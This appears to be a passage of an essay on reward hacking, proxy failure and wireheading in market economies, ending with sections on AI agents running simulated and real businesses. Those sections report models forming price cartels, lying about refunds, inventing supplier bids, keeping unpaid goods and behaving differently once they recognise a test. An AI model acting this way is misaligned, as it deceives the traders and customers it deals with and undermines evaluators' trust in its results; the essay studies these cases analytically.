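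The term "reward hacking" fits better when the sale itself harms the buyer, because people normally take a sale as evidence that the buyer benefits. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* discusses OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma sold while playing down the risk of addiction. Doctors prescribed it, pharmacies dispensed it, and the consulting firm McKinsey proposed paying distributors a rebate when patients overdosed. Over two decades, hundreds of thousands of people in the United States died of opioid overdoses. Purdue and its owners later agreed to a settlement of about $7 billion. The people involved didn't need to conspire, because they could all make money from a product customers would pay for.

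A reader of the essay replied that capitalism had worked as designed by supplying what consumers wanted, and that the fault lay in the gap between what they wanted and what was good for them. That is partly right, but it overlooks where the desires came from. Patients whose doctors had called the drug safe did not choose to become addicted, and the welfare theorem does not cover such cases because it assumes that buyers and sellers have the same information.

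The looser definition suggested by Laidlaw and colleagues' work doesn't require a designer, and OxyContin's sales fit it fairly well. Purdue also had a marketing plan, so it makes sense to say that the firm exploited the measure. But a harmful practice can also spread without a plan, because the firms that stumble on it outgrow the rest. It would then be more accurate to say that competition exploited the measure, and this is the strongest objection to the original argument.

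### Targets inside the economy

People in a market economy set measures for each other all the time, and the people being measured often game them. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, collected examples in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of them, universities hope for good teaching but mostly reward published research.

John and colleagues describe a scheme at the manufacturer Lincoln Electric that paid typists for each keystroke. Some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. They also describe how French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats in 1902 by paying for rat tails. Live rats without tails were soon running around the city, and some people bred rats for the reward, like the cobra breeders in the story from colonial India.

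Employers often pay a fixed wage instead of paying for measured output, and Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why this can be sensible. Suppose a worker divides her day between making parts and maintaining a machine, and her employer can count only the parts. On a fixed wage, she may be willing to do both. If the employer pays her for each part, she loses pay for every hour she spends on maintenance, so she does less of it, and a higher payment makes her neglect it more. If maintenance matters enough, the employer does best to pay nothing extra for parts, even though it wants more of them.

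The bank Wells Fargo pressed its staff hard to sell more products to each customer, and many of them met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. The employees had deceived the customers, but the accounts existed and the bank counted them correctly, so this was reward hacking in the narrow sense.

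Competition limits such behaviour, because a firm loses money if its internal targets drift too far from what customers will pay for. John and colleagues think gaming is probably a bigger problem in economies without markets. They retell what they call an apocryphal story about a Soviet factory that had to produce a certain number of nails and made millions of flimsy, unusable ones. When the planners switched to a target for weight, the factory made a single enormous nail.

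The nail factory may be a legend, but it illustrates a real difference between planned and market economies. Soviet planners gave their economy measures that stood for what they intended, so the original argument doesn't rule out reward hacking in a planned economy. In a market economy, builders would have bought their nails elsewhere, which is a check the nail factory didn't face. But this check can be weak. Wells Fargo's staff opened unwanted accounts for years, and the bank stayed in business.

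These cases don't refute the argument about the economy as a whole, because in each one a particular employer or official chose the measure. But they make its conclusion less reassuring, because many people and firms can still reward hack even if the economy as a whole cannot.

AI agents could add to the problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI systems that shop for people but have an imperfect idea of what those people want. If each shopper is a small part of the market and the mistakes are independent, they roughly cancel out, and prices still reflect what people want. If the mistakes are all in the same direction, perhaps because a seller has found out how to manipulate a popular model, prices mislead producers as well as the people whose agents made the mistakes.

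Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence, from experiments and real markets, that separate pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The algorithms are not reward hacking from their owners' point of view, because they earn the profit the owners wanted. But they weaken the competition that brought the price down from 60 towards 20 in the earlier example.

### Failure without a designer

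John and colleagues offer a broader account that doesn't require anyone to design or intend anything. In their account, a regulator, which is any system with an apparent goal, rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. They predict pressure towards "proxy failure", in which the proxy stops tracking the goal, whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are enough ways to raise it without serving the goal. Other forces may hold this pressure back.

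John and colleagues' examples include female fish that prefer males with bright red or orange colouring, which tends to go with good health. Some males have evolved to make a different pigment that looks similar and may be easier to produce. The females are the regulator and colour is the proxy, though the fish don't need to understand this. John and colleagues apply the same terms to the economy, with the market as the regulator, companies as the agents, profit and GDP as the proxies, and prosperity and well-being as the goal. On this account, a market economy can suffer proxy failure, and they give environmental damage as an example.

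They are right that selection can exploit a proxy without anyone planning it, but their argument is weak where it treats well-being as the market's goal. The fish's preference has an apparent goal because females that chose healthy mates left more surviving offspring, which helps to explain why the preference exists. Well-being doesn't obviously explain why markets exist. *The Evolution of the Market* points out that evolution selects whatever is good at replicating itself. So if markets have spread by a kind of evolution, they are presumably good at spreading, but not necessarily good for people. Sternberg (2025) goes further in *Spontaneous Order*, holding that unplanned orders have no purpose at all.

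Well-being seems to be the goal of the people who judge the market, not of the market itself. If voters support free markets because they expect prosperity and get a poisoned river, the market has still failed by their standard. John and colleagues define "proxy failure" as a divergence between proxy and goal, and they chose the term partly because "hacking" suggests intention. An economy can fail in this sense even if nobody gave it a reward to hack.

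### Corporations as misaligned AI

Several writers have compared corporations, or capitalism as a whole, to a misaligned AI. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests that pursuing profit was for a long time close to improving people's lives, though never identical to it, and that the two may now have diverged. According to *A market is a neural network*, anyone who worries about AI taking over the world should be similarly worried about markets, which have already done so. The economist Glen Weyl draws a less gloomy comparison in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective human systems.

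The comparison helps explain how a system can do great harm without anyone in it wanting to. It also suggests that companies might lose a safeguard against such harm if they replaced their employees with AI systems. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* notes that companies have so far had to rely on human employees, whose consciences have sometimes stopped a harmful but profitable plan.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out the main objections. Boeing can design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on the parts at the same time. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than have its strongest player play for it. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. Managers also have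 their own interests, so an executive may turn down a profitable crime because she would be the one to go to prison. A commenter on an essay by Carlsmith likewise objects that corporations are made of people and are not coherent single agents.

These are good reasons to think that a corporation is less dangerous than a superintelligent AI with the same goal would be. They don't show that the goal is good, and a corporation can do serious harm without superhuman strategy, as Purdue did by selling OxyContin.

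The objection about coherence is stronger against treating a whole economy as an AI than against treating a firm as one. A firm at least has directors and a set of accounts, while an economy may not have stable preferences. If Ann prefers apples and Ben prefers nuts, whether they would trade nuts for apples depends on which of them owns the nuts. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes capitalist society as a kind of superintelligence whose ultimate goal is everyone's self-interest, roughly weighted by how much capital they control. But like Negishi's weights, these weights reflect who owns what, and nobody set them as a goal for society.

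*A market is a neural network* faces a similar difficulty. Its author bets that the comparison could be made mathematically exact, but admits to not having worked out how a network's learning process would correspond to a market's. A network learns by reducing an error that its developer defines. The analogy would need an equivalent of that error for the whole economy, and each firm's profit doesn't provide one, since competition can reduce total profit.

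An economy without a goal can still be dangerous. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* is by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook and has become increasingly convinced that markets are leading the world towards an uncontrollable AI that will probably kill everyone. For that to happen, each company would only need to ignore harm that falls mostly on other people, as with the dye works, and none would have to exploit a faulty measure.

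## Can an economy stimulate its own reward?

Wireheading requires a reward signal that steers the whole system and an agent that can act on that signal. A market economy arguably has neither. It has millions of prices, wages and bank balances but no single number that the whole economy responds to, and although it contains many agents, it is not itself an agent. If this argument is right, an economy can't wirehead, though it can still fail badly in other ways.

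Whether an economy is a single agent matters less than it seems to. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes a good case that a market as a whole need not choose like a single agent, even if nobody can drain free money out of it. But EURISKO's rule H59 succeeded by taking credit it hadn't earned, without any planning. Competition could likewise favour firms that fake good results over firms that achieve them, even if the economy has no preferences.

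So the argument depends mostly on the economy having no central signal. GDP isn't one, because bakers would bake the same amount of bread if the statistics office doubled its estimate by mistake. A central bank's interest rate comes closer, because if someone falsified the price index the bank relies on, the bank might set the wrong rate, which would affect borrowers across the country. Still, the rate is one influence among many, and the person who falsified the index would have acted for her own reasons. Money is a more serious candidate, because nearly every firm needs it to survive.

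### Coins and goods

Suppose an economy has 100 identical goods for sale and 1,000 coins, and people spend every coin once. If all the goods sell, each costs 1,000 / 100 = 10 coins. A counterfeiter makes 100 extra coins that nobody can tell from real ones. The price rises to 1,100 / 100 = 11 coins, so the counterfeiter's coins buy 100 / 11 ≈ 9.1 goods. Everyone else now gets about 90.9 goods for the 1,000 coins that used to buy all 100.

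In general, n counterfeit coins buy 100 × n / (1,000 + n) goods.

| Counterfeit coins | Price of one good | Goods the counterfeiter gets | Goods everyone else gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 11 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Now suppose there is no counterfeiter, but everyone's coins double overnight. The price rises to 20, and each person can buy what she could buy before. This is like giving the cleaning robot 2 points per unit of dust instead of 1, which changes only the scale of the scores.

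A robot whose only goal is a high number in its register fully achieves that goal by writing 1,000,000 there. The counterfeiter's coins, however, are useful only while other people make goods and accept coins for them, and no quantity of coins will buy more than the 100 goods that exist. Extra money can therefore reward one person at other people's expense, but it doesn't reward the economy as a whole.

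The example assumes that the quantity of goods is fixed, that prices adjust at once and that nobody owes anyone money. If the counterfeiter shops before prices rise, she gets 10 goods instead of 9.1. If workers are idle, extra spending may put some of them to work and raise output above 100 goods. Doubling everyone's coins also helps borrowers and hurts lenders, because a debt of 100 coins is worth 10 goods before the doubling and 5 after it. Some of these effects are good, but they all work through what people make or owe, and the new coins are not themselves goods.

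### Tampering by participants

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, treats counterfeiting as a human form of wireheading. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but a counterfeiter creates it directly, without producing either. Yampolskiy calls the result "counterfeit utility".

The comparison works for the counterfeiter, but Yampolskiy's description of money as something like society's measure of utility is harder to accept. By that measure, doubling everyone's money would be a great improvement, even if no one could buy more than before.

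Yampolskiy applies the idea widely, to cheating students, paid product reviews, fake brand-name goods and sex with contraception. Some of these fit the narrower terms, reward hacking and tampering, better than others. A student who copies a classmate's essay is reward hacking, because she leaves the grading process intact, while one who breaks into the school's computer and changes her grade is tampering. Contraception fits either term only if evolution is seen as a designer whose goals people ought to respect.

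A government that prints money to pay its bills gains goods the same way the counterfeiter does. If it prints 1,000 coins in the example, it can buy half of everything for sale. The law allows this, and the government may spend the money on something people badly need, but it is still a participant changing a signal that others rely on. The amount it can gain this way is limited, because people who lose confidence in a currency turn to foreign money or barter.

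Creating money isn't always tampering, though. If the economy grows from 100 goods to 110, a central bank that adds 100 coins keeps the price at 10 coins per good. That seems more like maintaining a measuring instrument than interfering with it.

Accounting fraud is a clearer case. An executive whose bonus depends on reported profit can record sales that never happened, which falsifies an input to the rule that sets her reward. Wells Fargo's staff didn't need to do this, because the unwanted accounts they opened really existed.

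Traders can also falsify a price. Suppose a share last sold for 10, and a trader with two accounts sells one share from the first account to the second for 20. She has gained nothing yet, since she paid herself. But the latest recorded price is now 20, and an outsider who takes it as evidence of the share's value may pay 20 each for her other shares.

All these people gain only because someone else accepts the false number. The robot's register is different because the training program uses whatever value is in it.

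### The check from outside

A firm's managers can also fool themselves, but bankruptcy, the outer test that Gwern describes, doesn't depend on what they believe. A company as large as the retailer Sears may still take decades to fail.

Suppose a firm has 600 coins in the bank, takes 40 a month from customers and spends 100. Its managers can report a profit of 20 a month, but the balance still falls by 60 a month and runs out after ten months. The false report helps only if it persuades someone outside the firm, such as a lender, to put in more money. Fraud can therefore postpone bankruptcy while lenders believe it, but their loss is usually larger when they stop.

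Ordinary reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the bank balance, because a fake reward reinforces behaviour just as a real one does. A developer may eventually notice the dirty floor and discard the policy, which is a sort of bankruptcy, but the habit may be well established by then.

Developers can build an outer test into training. Gwern's example is DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents. Each agent learned quickly from points it earned within a match. After each set of matches, a slower process compared 30 agents by whether they had won, and replaced weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. An agent that earned many points while its team lost would eventually be replaced. This protects against badly chosen points, but not against an agent that can falsify the result of the match, because the outer test also relies on a recorded number.

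An outer test also fails if the people it is meant to check can switch it off. Gwern recounts how researchers made computerised gloves and socks that warned of heat and pressure, for patients who couldn't feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on.

Bailouts and monopoly can do something similar for firms. If a government gives the failing firm 60 coins a month, the firm survives without fooling anyone. A monopolist can waste a lot of money and still cover its costs because its customers have nowhere else to go. Gwern accepts that large firms can coast on monopoly or on their influence over regulators. But somebody still pays for the waste. The government's 60 coins come from taxpayers, or from people whose money buys less because of inflation, and the firm's false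 reports don't produce goods.

Bankruptcy also constrains only the parts of an economy, not the whole. Yampolskiy expects that if many intelligent machines compete for resources, those that wirehead will stagnate and lose to those that don't. A single dominant machine would not face this pressure because it would have no competitors, and the world economy has none either. If the world economy did have a central reward signal, and something inside it faked that signal, no rival economy could replace it.

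### An economy with a reward

The computer scientist Eric Baum built artificial economies that do have a central reward. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the "Hayek machine", named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which small computer programs trade with each other to solve a problem. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version.

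The programs' main task is to rearrange coloured blocks to match a model stack, and the system earns a reward only when the copy is complete. The programs bid for control of the blocks in a series of auctions. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and moves some blocks. It then collects the next winner's bid, along with any reward its moves earned. Programs that grow rich create altered copies of themselves, and those that lose their starting capital disappear.

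Suppose three programs solve a problem worth 10:

| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 7 from the second program | 3 |
| Second | 7 | 9 from the third program | 2 |
| Third | 9 | 10 as the reward | 1 |

The first program has no predecessor, so its payment of 4 leaves the system. The programs' profits add up to 10 − 4 = 6 because payments between programs cancel out. As a group, they therefore can't make money by trading among themselves.

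This result depends on Baum and Durdanovic's rules, which are that everything has an owner, trades are voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another receives. A program might still profit by getting another to overpay, but programs that keep overpaying go broke. In the long run, the surviving programs should be those that help earn the reward.

The machine worked well for its time. In its best run, it solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods managed stacks of eight at most. It had an instruction that counted how many blocks were already correct, and without this it reached stacks of about 50. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version that could solve stacks of any size, but only when given simple features and rewards for partial progress. The later machine also learned to unscramble about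 half of a Rubik's cube, and over several runs it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in Rush Hour, a game about moving cars out of a traffic jam.

The bids were useful estimates. In one Rush Hour solution, the winning bids rose from 6.7 to 13.9 as the cars got closer to the exit. The final reward was 13, so the last program slightly overpaid.

Baum and Durdanovic also experimented with breaking their own rules. When they chose the winning bidder partly at random, a program could lose control of the blocks to a lower bid, and the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks. In other runs, programs could gain money that no one had paid them, sometimes because of a bug. The system immediately learned to exploit this, and the programs stopped cooperating on the task.

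That is the best evidence that something like an economy can wirehead. The whole system received a reward, which reached the programs as money, and competition favoured the programs that could get money without earning it. No program needed to plan this, so an economy's reward signal can go wrong even if the economy isn't an agent.

Unlike the Hayek machine, a national economy has no assigned task, and its members want goods. The machine's programs needed money to survive and had no other use for it. A baker who notices that coins have become worthless can ask for eggs instead. As long as people want goods, they will eventually stop using a currency flooded with fake money, but the programs had no way to stop using theirs.

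### Selling the lever

This protection depends on people wanting something other than the signal, and sellers have some influence over what people want. *A market is a neural network* describes the market as a device for finding whatever lever people can't stop pulling. Sellers have had thousands of years to refine alcohol and much less time to refine endless scrolling. If someone invented a safe, cheap electrode for the human brain, firms would presumably compete to sell it.

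The customers would then be wireheading, but the firms would not, because their sales would be real and their accounts correct. The economy would still be responding to what people were willing to buy, as it did when they were buying bread. Someone who thinks an economy exists to make people feel good might call this a success, though most people would probably see it as a disaster.

One limit is that customers have to pay. Olds's rats got their current for free, but a person who pressed a lever all day would soon have no wages to spend on it. This limit is weak for pleasures that leave people able to work, and it could disappear if machines did the work instead. Yampolskiy suggests that people object to wireheading partly because wireheads are a drain on society, and would object less if intelligent machines could supply almost unlimited wealth.

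### An economy without customers

Machines could also take over the buying. In the Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines companies whose workers are robots and whose managers and shareholders are computer programs. One company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever, whether or not any person wanted steel or robots.

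Suppose each round of trade turns every 100 tonnes of steel into robots that mine 120 tonnes. Steel output would grow more than sixfold in ten rounds. This would look like rapid economic growth, but none of the steel would have become things people use, such as cars or frying pans.

The essay also explains why this shouldn't normally happen. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones had to sell to those companies, so every chain of trade should lead back to a human customer. People also own the companies, at least indirectly, and have no reason to pay for a loop that gives them nothing. Such loops would therefore arise only by accident, according to Slate Star Codex, perhaps in an economy with a hundred layers of companies, each serving the next slightly wrongly. It cites two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20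 million.

This reply applies better to how companies begin than to how they continue. A steel company founded to supply carmakers could gradually find that robot makers were better customers, without anyone deciding to leave people out. Human owners are the more reliable safeguard because they will want dividends they can spend, but that safeguard disappears if the owners are software too.

Such a loop would be pointless, but it wouldn't be wireheading, because the steel and the robots would exist. The essay also predicts, half-seriously, that these companies might hack into the stock market and set their own share prices, which is closer to wireheading. If a company's software aimed only at a high share price, this would be wireheading in the strict sense, but by each company separately rather than by the economy. In the same way, a building isn't a wireheader because a hundred robots inside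 it write to their own registers. The floors would be just as dirty, though, and an economy whose companies had all stopped working would be no better off because it lacked a central signal.

### AI agents that run businesses

Unlike an economy, a business run by one AI agent has a single decision-maker and often a single number to raise. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes the same test, mentions daily fees, negotiations and suppliers who act against the agent's interests.

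An agent could raise its score in several ways, which call for different names:

| What the agent does | The sales ledger | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises the price of a drink that keeps selling out | Real sales, correctly recorded | Market behaviour |
| Agrees with a competitor to keep prices high | Real sales, correctly recorded | Market abuse |
| Promises a customer a refund and never pays it | Real sales, but a refund is missing from the payments | Market abuse |
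| Records sales that never took place | False entries | Reward tampering, if the ledger sets the agent's reward |

If the ledger determines only a test score, as in an evaluation, false entries tamper with the score but not with a reward. If the ledger determines neither a score nor a reward, false entries are ordinary accounting fraud.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent is colluding or just charging a high price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how the sellers would react to each other. In a cartel, a seller that undercuts the others has to expect them to respond with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. Two agents might both charge high prices without being ready to retaliate in this way, and an observer couldn't tell from the prices alone.

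*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average, about 43% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Warning them that someone would monitor their behaviour lowered the price only to 1.62. Agents told to avoid collusion charged 1.90 on average, yet their profits were lower than without the instruction. High prices with lower profits look more like confusion than successful collusion, although customers would have paid more in either case.

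Communication seems to make collusion easier. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. It also cites a study in which the most collusive model wrote openly that it intended to cooperate, while the model with the most faithful written reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, so it only weakly indicates how often AI agents collude in real ones.

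The behaviour of Andon Labs' agents was often less ambiguous. According to the company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, three earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, earned far more than its rivals. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and did none of the other things, but it also earned less.

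The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that didn't exist, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

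Three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 did not collude, but all deceived suppliers (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, more than Opus 5 had earned, so an agent evidently doesn't need a cartel to do well in this test.

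These agents gained money by cheating other traders, and the money really was in the simulated account, so their conduct was market abuse rather than reward tampering. Whether it was also reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. An agent told to do whatever it takes has arguably followed its instructions when it forms a cartel, but an owner who wanted a law-abiding business would have good reason to complain.

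Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may cheat them more readily than it would real ones, or it may behave unusually well because it thinks someone is watching.

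Tests with real customers avoid some of this uncertainty. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by AI agents, with more than $14,000 in sales. The company monitored the agents for deception, reward hacking and attempts to scam customers. In late 2026 it followed this with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three leading models started five businesses each, and that every business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card.

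All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service. Profit over 77 hours was a poor measure of the ability to run a business, because the agent that attempted the least had the smallest average loss.

Profit was harder to fake than sales would have been. An agent could in principle have used its debit card to buy from its own shop. That would have added one sale, but the agent would have been paying itself and would have lost the card-processing fee.
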